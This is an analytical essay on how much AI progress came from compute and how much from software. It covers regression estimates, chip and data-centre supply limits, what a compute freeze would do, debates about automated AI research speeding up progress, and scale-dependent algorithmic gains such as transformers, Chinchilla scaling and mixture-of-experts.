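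This calculation credits software with whatever progress compute doesn't explain, so the result depends heavily on the slope. The slope comes from only two model families, and the researchers saw the gains from compute level off slightly among the largest models. This was partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text. Correcting for this made a straight line fit better, but a curve that flattens with scale still fit best. If the slope at the frontier were 0.35 instead of 0.454, software's share would be about 60 percent.

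The paper's model also assumes that software improves only because experiment compute grows. If that is right, compute caused the 46 percent of progress credited to software as well as the other 54. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the split cannot be evidence for or against one.

### Secret sauce

A much larger role for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They credit compute with 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Their sample is 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They estimated each model's compute from its parameters and training tokens, and fitted

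$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score after correcting for lucky guesses and $c$ is training compute. The term $\delta_t$ covers progress that all developers share in a given period, $\nu_j$ covers developer $j$'s lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon$ covers anything specific to the individual model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to it, which would raise a model's score from 30 percent to about 49 percent.

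Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 log-odds between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about nineteen months apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 a year, in line with the older estimates.

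Differences between developers are larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute, and the most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, get about 61 times as much. The evidence for frontier laboratories is weak. The coefficients for OpenAI and Anthropic correspond to advantages of about 10-fold and 9-fold, but each coefficient is barely larger than its standard error. Efficiency also varies a lot among models from a single developer. Once date, developer and compute are accounted for, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

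To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, a gain of 2.5 log-odds, and compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. Compute contributed 2.9 log-odds, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3.

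Below the frontier, software mattered far more. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 percent with 10²³·¹ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0 percent with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction in compute among the major developers. With smaller developers included, the compute needed to pass 15 percent fell about 8,000-fold. Shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. However, Mertens and colleagues count access to a larger "teacher" model as secret sauce, and the student model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

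The frontier result is weaker than it looks, because compute at the frontier did not grow 5,000-fold over this period. Epoch AI's trend of 5-fold growth a year implies about a 13-fold increase over the nineteen months between Llama 2 70B (July 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample for its period, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023, with roughly 10 to 50 times as much compute. The comparison therefore includes an increase in compute that OpenAI had already made before Llama 2 was released.

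The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. It is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest run in Epoch AI's database. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without estimates from that source, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the final period. Compute then rose about 80-fold and contributed 1.5 log-odds, against 0.7 for shared progress. That is about twice the contribution of shared progress, instead of four times.

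Another problem is that the regression's estimate of compute's effect depends on model size. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. At 0.47, even a 5,000-fold increase in compute explains only about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The larger models also imply shared progress of about 50-fold, or roughly 11-fold a year, instead of 7.5-fold. That estimate is very rough because it rests on so few models, but they are the ones closest to the frontier.

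Software's share is 44 percent if the 7.5-fold gain is combined with the 13-fold growth in compute that the trend implies. The disagreement with the other studies is therefore mostly about which two models to compare, and much less about how fast software improved.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The period studied matters because the balance between compute and software has changed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that each new GPT model used to be about 100 times larger than the last, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-5 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, judging by its ratio to Grok 4, and GPT-4 used roughly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵, so compute grew 2.5-fold to 10-fold. Capability rose by 1.05 units on the combined benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. At their average slope of capability against compute, compute explains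 0.15 to 0.39 units, which leaves 63 to 85 percent of the gain for software. This is only a rough guide because the slope comes from Llama models without reasoning training, but a study that stopped in 2023 would have missed the change in balance.

The estimates also depend on how capability is measured. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of later training, and different benchmarks can give different results. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared software gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. They also left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Putting those models back made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

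Some of the highest estimates of software progress measure how fast developers catch up to capabilities that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes software progress of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Combined with 5-fold annual growth in compute, that gives software a share of 41 to 72 percent. But the 60-fold figure is Scher's catch-up rate, so it isn't comparable with the growth in compute for the largest training runs. Software's share also stops being meaningful when models are compared at a fixed score. Minitron 4B used less compute than Flan-UL2 and scored slightly higher, so software accounts for more than 100 percent of the gain.

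Software's share also depends on what counts as software. In the comparison between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, shared progress alone gives software about 19 percent of the combined gain from compute and software. Adding the difference between the two companies raises that to about 26 percent, and adding GPT-4.5's inefficiency makes software's contribution negative. The share changes even more depending on how scale-dependent algorithms are counted. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a total software gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, of which 1,309-fold comes from scale-dependent changes. Against seven orders of magnitude of compute, software's share is about a third if those changes count as software, and about 4 percent if they are credited to the compute that made them effective.

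Some studies count data as a separate category. In image classification, Epoch AI attributes about 45 percent of progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to larger datasets. It uses the Shapley method, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have been added. For the invented developer's fall in loss, where software's share was 26 or 41 percent depending on the order, the Shapley share would be about 34 percent. Language-model studies usually count larger datasets as compute, because every extra token takes compute to process. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year.

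The hardest problem would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. Compute and software both grew steadily, so at the frontier a graph of progress against compute looks much like a graph of progress against time. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, each unit of $\ln$ compute adds $k$ units of capability, and software adds $b$ units a year, then

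$$0.55 = k \ln 5 + b$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, and the frontier record fits the following four equally well. With $k = 0.34$, software contributes nothing. With $k = 0.20$, the value from the LLaMA 2 family, software's share is 41 percent. With the average of 0.168 it is 51 percent, and with the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12 it is 65 percent.

That is why Ho, Denain and colleagues took $k$ from families of models that share a recipe. Their full range for software's contribution is still 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total. A leading laboratory that kept its compute flat for several years while improving its software would provide much better evidence, but none has done so.

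## What would happen if compute stopped growing

The argument for a gradual takeoff assumes that most past gains came from compute, and that nobody can increase the supply of chips, power, data centres and money severalfold in a few months, however many AI researchers a laboratory has. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made an early version of this argument in 2022. It expected more efficient hardware and algorithms to keep AI advancing, but probably not fast enough to make up for slower growth in compute.

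The premise about past progress is shaky, because estimates of compute's share of that progress range from about 40 percent to 80 or 90 percent. The premise about hardware has better evidence.

### How fast hardware can grow

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced chips that Nvidia, AMD and others design for AI. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its 15 October results call. It is adding a factory for 3-nanometre chips in Tainan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, roughly 15 to 20 months after the call. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second factory and is installing the machines. Volume production there will start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than the company first planned.

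Customers want more chips than these factories can make. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Chipmaking equipment is also scarce. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage each year.

The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has nevertheless grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Better chips account for part of the difference. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the compute in them doubled because the newer ones are more powerful. Another part probably comes from giving AI a larger share of factory output, which can't continue for long. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brings in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue, according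 to *台积电季度净利润创新高* (郑, 2026). Taking over the other 32 percent would raise revenue from that category by less than half.

Training compute for frontier models has grown about 5-fold a year, twice as fast as the compute in chips sold. Longer training runs explain some of the gap, and developers have presumably covered the rest by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into their biggest runs. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the largest training systems over time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while a site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about a 160-fold increase in raw computing speed over four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

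Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the product. When compute grows 5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If developers kept starting projects ten times larger every 17 months, but each took a year longer than the last, they would finish one only every 29 months, and growth would fall to about 2.6-fold a year.

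Money is also a limit. In theory investors could pay for several more orders of magnitude of compute, but the next steps cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain. Epoch AI therefore expects them to invest in smaller stages and check the revenue before going further. The laboratories' budgets do not yet show this caution. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. But TSMC plans to invest 60 to 64 billion dollars in 2026, and analysts on average expect about 75 billion in 2027, a rise of only a fifth.

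The evidence on power and data centres is thinner. When TSMC plans its capacity, it considers power supply, data-centre construction and its customers' finances, and it has sent a team to the United States to check the first two. After accounting for all three, it still expects demand to exceed supply, so chips seem to be a tighter limit than electricity for now. However, TSMC said this while trying to reassure investors on a day when Asian chip shares were falling sharply, so its account is not neutral.

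These limits slow the growth of compute without stopping it. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecast enough chips by 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The central figure is about 1,800 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew 5-fold a year from Grok 4 in 2025, it would reach that figure in early 2030, so on that forecast chip output alone would not force a slowdown this decade. The newer estimates of lead times are less optimistic.

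### The arithmetic of a freeze

To see what software could do alone, suppose that compute stopped growing altogether. If $s$ is the software share and $m$ is how many times faster software improves than before, the speed of progress relative to the past is

$$v = s\,m$$

If compute stopped growing and software kept improving at its old rate ($m = 1$), progress would fall to 46 percent of its old speed, using Tadepalli's figure for software's share of the growth in time horizons. To restore the old speed, software would have to improve 1/0.46, or about 2.2, times as fast. To fit ten years of progress at the old speed into one year, it would have to improve 10/0.46, or about 22, times as fast.

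| Software share | Speed after the freeze | Time horizon doubles every | Speed-up to restore the old pace | Speed-up for ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 35 months | 5 | 50 |
| 46% | 46% | 15 months | 2.2 | 22 |
| 59% | 59% | 12 months | 1.7 | 17 |

The third column starts from the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. The last row uses the share that follows from Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold software progress a year.

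The software share matters a lot to what happens if nobody speeds up research, but less to whether an explosion is possible. If the share is 20 percent rather than 46, the required speed-up is 2.3 times larger, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what automated researchers could do. Ten years of progress would fit into one year at either share if they made software improve 100 times faster, and at neither if they made it improve three times faster.

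A 22-fold speed-up would also have to last all year. At the growth rates behind the 46 percent figure, effective compute grows almost 16-fold a year, or about a trillion-fold in ten years. With compute frozen, software would have to provide that whole gain in one year. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for pretraining took nine years.

### A slowdown instead of a freeze

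The arithmetic above lets software improve as before when compute stops. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes a harsher assumption, which is that software improves only through experiments that use compute:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency and $E$ is experiment compute. The exponent $\lambda$ is how strongly research responds to more experiments, and $\beta$ is how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If experiment compute stopped growing, software would still improve, but its growth rate would start at the 46 percent in the table and fall towards zero.

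Both the time horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that makes their growth rates proportional, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modelled a realistic slowdown using OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at the old rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing as fast as in the forecast's final year. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the old trend would suggest. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

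The delays could be even longer if extra compute helps less at large scale, as a curve fitted to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families suggests. Under that curve, AI's ability to do one-week tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

The researchers also added human labour to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, freezing compute would remove about 90 percent of progress, and the growing staff would provide the rest.

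These projections depend on the assumption that experiments limit research, which the researchers themselves call contestable. Their measurements within model families cannot confirm it, because other models of progress also predict a constant relationship between compute and the time horizon. Evidence from 2026 also fits poorly with a model in which progress follows compute. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes METR's evaluators as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although experiment compute could still have contributed.

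### Why a past share is a poor forecast

Software's share of past AI progress reflects laboratories increasing compute much faster than research labour. OpenAI's staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, takes almost five years to grow tenfold, while frontier training compute takes about a year and a half. The share therefore doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in research effort would achieve.

Software's share of past progress can be small because research effort grew slowly, even if software improves readily with more effort. Suppose every doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency. If cumulative effort grows 1.6-fold a year and compute 5-fold, software accounts for only 23 percent of progress. If AI systems then multiplied cumulative effort by 100 in a year, software efficiency would also rise 100-fold, much more than the 8-fold yearly gain that compute and software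 had previously produced together.

A laboratory can also move its existing chips to other work. Serving customers takes about half of OpenAI's compute, and final training runs take perhaps a twentieth. Moving all the chips that serve customers into a final run would make that run about eleven times larger, equivalent to about a year and a half of growth at the old rate. Moving everything into experiments would roughly double experiment compute. Each move works only once and gives up the customer revenue that pays for the chips.

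Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), expects commercial pressure to push the other way. As the leading laboratories' total compute grows and they prepare to go public, he doubts they can keep devoting the same fraction of it to internal research. Even if a laboratory accepted the lost revenue because it believed an intelligence explosion was close, its investors might not.

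The most serious problem for the optimistic reading is still that past software gains may have needed growing compute. If so, the 46 percent figure overstates what software would have achieved on fixed hardware, and the 2.2-fold and 22-fold speed-ups in the table are too low.

### Erdil and Barnett

Ege Erdil, whose statistical work on image classifiers produced one of the early efficiency estimates, does not find a software-only explosion plausible. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, his main reasons are that AI research needs compute for experiments and that AI systems need data from the real world. His extrapolation of trends in AI's economic impact also suggests that full automation of remote work is around a decade away, and he expects those trends to slow. For full automation to arrive within a few years, growth in AI's real-world impact would have to speed up suddenly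 by an order of magnitude, and he sees no mechanism for this.

In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett also doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Their view doesn't rule out an explosion, but it implies a small one. If effective compute grows 10-fold to 16-fold a year, ordinary progress covers an order of magnitude in a year or less.

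Forethought accepts that the shortage of compute for experiments is one of the strongest objections to a software-only intelligence explosion. It still sees a good chance that the shortage won't prevent one, though it describes its analysis as a rough research note. The disagreement is mostly about how well more thinking can replace experiments.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel answers the point about data in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He funded a comparison of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so AI systems might be able to do it too. This is a good answer for pretraining,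 but it is less convincing for long office tasks, where the useful data may be records of how people do the work.

### Lambert's frictions

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that AI systems already help improve AI. In his March 2026 post *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicted that friction would keep the improvement closer to linear than exponential.

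Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI capability to AI research, while Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. So he can reject the term and still expect AI to do a great deal of research.

His main worry is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An agent can lower a model's loss on a test, but a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs,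 but it never changed his job.

Patel replies that narrow improvements in AI research tend to produce general ones. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the methods then worked in other areas. He also thinks researchers can measure progress well, for example through loss on unseen text or the speed at which a model masters an unfamiliar video game. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game. Patel's examples don't fully meet that objection, because in each case people chose the problems and judged the results.

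Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. He compares the situation to Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing. If a fraction $p$ of a job can be divided among $N$ workers and the rest cannot, the job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Even with unlimited workers, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/(1-p)$. For software research to run 22 times faster, the work that agents cannot divide among themselves must take up less than 4.6 percent of the time research takes now. If software's share is 20 percent, the limit falls to 2 percent. Restoring the old pace is much easier, because at a 46 percent share it is possible even if almost half of the work cannot be sped up.

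Lambert thinks a large part of research is hard to speed up. Many researchers can direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI systems to run into the same problem. He expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. Even if designing and testing took up half of a researcher's time, making them ten times faster would speed up the whole job only 1.8 times.

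A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or just the current bottleneck. The question is fair because Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra workers but not from faster ones. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person also speeds up sequential work, and Smith quotes Patel's estimate that AI systems already work at about that speed. But faster thinking wouldn't shorten a training experiment that takes a week on a given set of chips.

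The remaining obstacle Lambert describes is that people decide who gets compute, and he doubts they will give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone. He calls this obstacle minor in itself. He would revise his view if AI systems began producing foundational breakthroughs.

### Naam's calculation

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks full automation would not fix this, because automated researchers would face the same diminishing returns as people.

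One of his main pieces of evidence, given in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), is that OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held steadily, each doubling of tokens would yield about 7 percent more experiments. But the number of experiments may be the wrong measure. If compute limits how many a laboratory can run, researchers might use the extra tokens to choose better experiments, and the count would hardly change.

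Naam makes a similar argument about large groups of agents. He finds that they often solve problems faster, but that group size does much less to help them solve harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. Mathematics offers a possible counterexample. Introducing the essay on his blog, Smith writes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI research to follow mathematics because laboratories can check whether a new training recipe works without understanding why. But checking a recipe, unlike checking a proof, requires a training run.

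Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. That claim is now out of date, because data METR published in November show that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, though. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4-fold a year, so the speed-up doesn't show what its AI systems could have achieved on a fixed stock of chips.

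## Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would depend on software gains alone. Those gains may be smaller than past ones, partly because some algorithms save much more compute in large models than in small ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised in November 2026, is the main attempt to test this. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues retrained older designs, measured how much compute each change saved, and tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

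### Small gains in small models

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The researchers replaced newer parts of a small modern transformer with those used around 2017, such as the way the network represents each token's position, the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training, and the functions inside each layer. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before 2017 that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. In each case they calculated how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

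The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes at once gained only 7.9-fold over the LSTM. Most of the overlap is among the small changes to the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that in an earlier version of the experiments, the separate gains from these small changes multiplied to 3.5-fold, but together they gave 1.3-fold. Several of them probably fix the same problem, such as unstable training, which only has to be fixed once.

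For improvements they did not test, the researchers used gains of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), all taken from other papers. These bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

These measurements are for models that used about 10¹⁵ FLOP and reached a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200). Hardware improved faster than software at this scale. The researchers estimate that algorithms may have become only about 20-fold more efficient for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, while ten years of chip improvement under Moore's law gives 32-fold.

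### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The missing gain could come from changes that matter more in larger models. To look for them, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and fitted a scaling law to each. They set the minimum possible loss to 1.9 for both.

Suppose the loss above the floor is $A_o C^{-\alpha_o}$ for the old design and $A_n C^{-\alpha_n}$ for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute the old design would need gives the compute-equivalent gain at training compute $C$:

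$$G(C) = \left(\frac{A_o}{A_n}\right)^{1/\alpha_o} C^{\,\alpha_n/\alpha_o - 1}$$

If the exponents are the same, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant, as it was for the hypothetical developer whose new method saved tenfold at every scale. If the new design has a larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, and even a small difference matters. The researchers measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer. If the LSTM's were 0.07, the gain would grow about 2.1-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, and 44-fold over five.

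The LSTM had a smaller exponent than the transformer. In the earlier version of the experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 28-fold at 10¹⁷. The 2017-style transformer and the modern one had almost the same exponent in the same tests, so the small changes between them seem to give roughly the same gain at every scale. Two different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters, also gave nearly the same exponent.

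If the transformer's advantage over older designs kept growing with compute, that could explain why Ho and colleagues saw no clear slowdown in progress after its release, even though no design of similar importance replaced it. They estimated that advantage as a single figure for all scales, 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other major change that depended on scale was how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and his co-authors recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at similar rates. Their rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

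Gundlach's team did not train any models for this comparison. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for the loss is correct:

$$L = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. They used the formula to find the loss under Kaplan's rule, then calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need for the same loss. With 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens.

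| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The table comes from putting different amounts of compute into the researchers' formula. Developers lost almost nothing by following Kaplan's rule at 10²⁰ FLOP, which helps explain why the mistake was hard to notice. The calculation shows how much the correction could have saved. The actual savings are unknown because nobody knows which rule many developers were following.

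### The total

The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023 on their trend line.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

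Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 percent of the total. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times as large as the 3,360-fold gain. The researchers suggest that better data, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations they did not test could explain the rest.

Their total has changed a lot between versions. The first version gave 6,930-fold, as does the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. Forethought quotes another early figure, 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, which covers two more years of growth in compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same calculation gives only 155-fold, so software efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. The share from scale-dependent changes has been more stable, at close to 90 percent in both the first version and the latest.

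The largest models of 2023 were trained with far more than 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and GPT-4 used at least about a thousand times that amount. If the fitted lines continue that far, scale-dependent changes gave the leading laboratories a much larger gain than the table shows and accounted for a larger share of the total gain.

### The same models, two rates of progress

If an algorithm's gain grows with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older method the researcher compares it with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary (dense) transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without using more FLOP per token.

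Suppose that all developers use mixture-of-experts models and discover nothing new for three years, while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models. The researchers assume that a mixture-of-experts model always gives a 2-fold gain over a dense transformer. They estimate that its gain over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year. The starting gain of 1,000 below is invented.

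| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

A researcher would report rapid software progress if they compared the models with an LSTM, but none if they compared them with a dense transformer. Both comparisons would be accurate, even though the software is the same in all four years. The gain over the LSTM grows only because the LSTM would have fallen further behind as scale increased.

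A laboratory trying to improve its best model already uses the transformer, so it cannot gain again by switching from LSTMs. Estimates that fit old and new models together, as the 22,000-fold estimate does, may still include the benefit of that switch years after it happened.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments ran on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old, and stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in the final estimate. The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When the researchers made that difference 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the top of that range exceeds the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain. Throughout the range, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total on a log scale.

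The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers tuned the learning rate with equal effort for every design, but they did not search all the other settings at every size, which would have taken a great deal of compute. Their standard LSTM had a single layer, and error signals were passed back through only 32 tokens at a time during training. Better settings might have made the LSTM scale better and reduced the transformer's advantage. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study with better settings found only a small difference.

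The transformer's exponent is uncertain too. Another group, using the same tokenizer and slightly different data, found values from 0.092 to 0.106, close to the 0.093 here. DeepMind found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. DeepMind's value differs from 0.093 by more than the 25 percent change that moved the total so much, though a change in data would probably affect the LSTM's exponent as well.

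The study leaves out several kinds of progress. The researchers did no experiments on data, where the gains may be large, and they stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning on reasoning became important. Every model read sequences of only 128 tokens, so the tests could not detect improvements that let a model use long documents. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that the small tweaks in the paper gave less than a 1.5-fold gain in total, and that tricks the paper did not consider gave another 2-fold.

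The broad pattern has some independent support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, divides algorithms into those that help at small scale and those that help only at large scale. The team tested several of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. Three changes that help at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), team member Josephson estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale, and that algorithms which need large compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

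This evidence is weaker than that from the scaling runs. The team tested only one model size and sorted the algorithms partly by looking up which models had used them. FlashAttention, one of the three successful changes, performs the same calculations in a way that suits the chip better. This saves time but not FLOP, so the 3.5-fold figure isn't directly comparable with the gains above.

### Mixture-of-experts models

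The weakest assumption in the total may be the constant 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two studies that both found larger gains, which grow with compute. One estimates about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other about 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, since the higher one is for the smaller scale.

With the more cautious 7-fold figure, the table's total would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, within a factor of two of the 22,000-fold estimate. Changes with a constant gain would then contribute only about 1.3-fold, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97 percent of the total on a log scale. This strengthens the paper's case and suggests that the 6.5-fold gap between the original total and the estimate may partly come from underestimating one algorithm.

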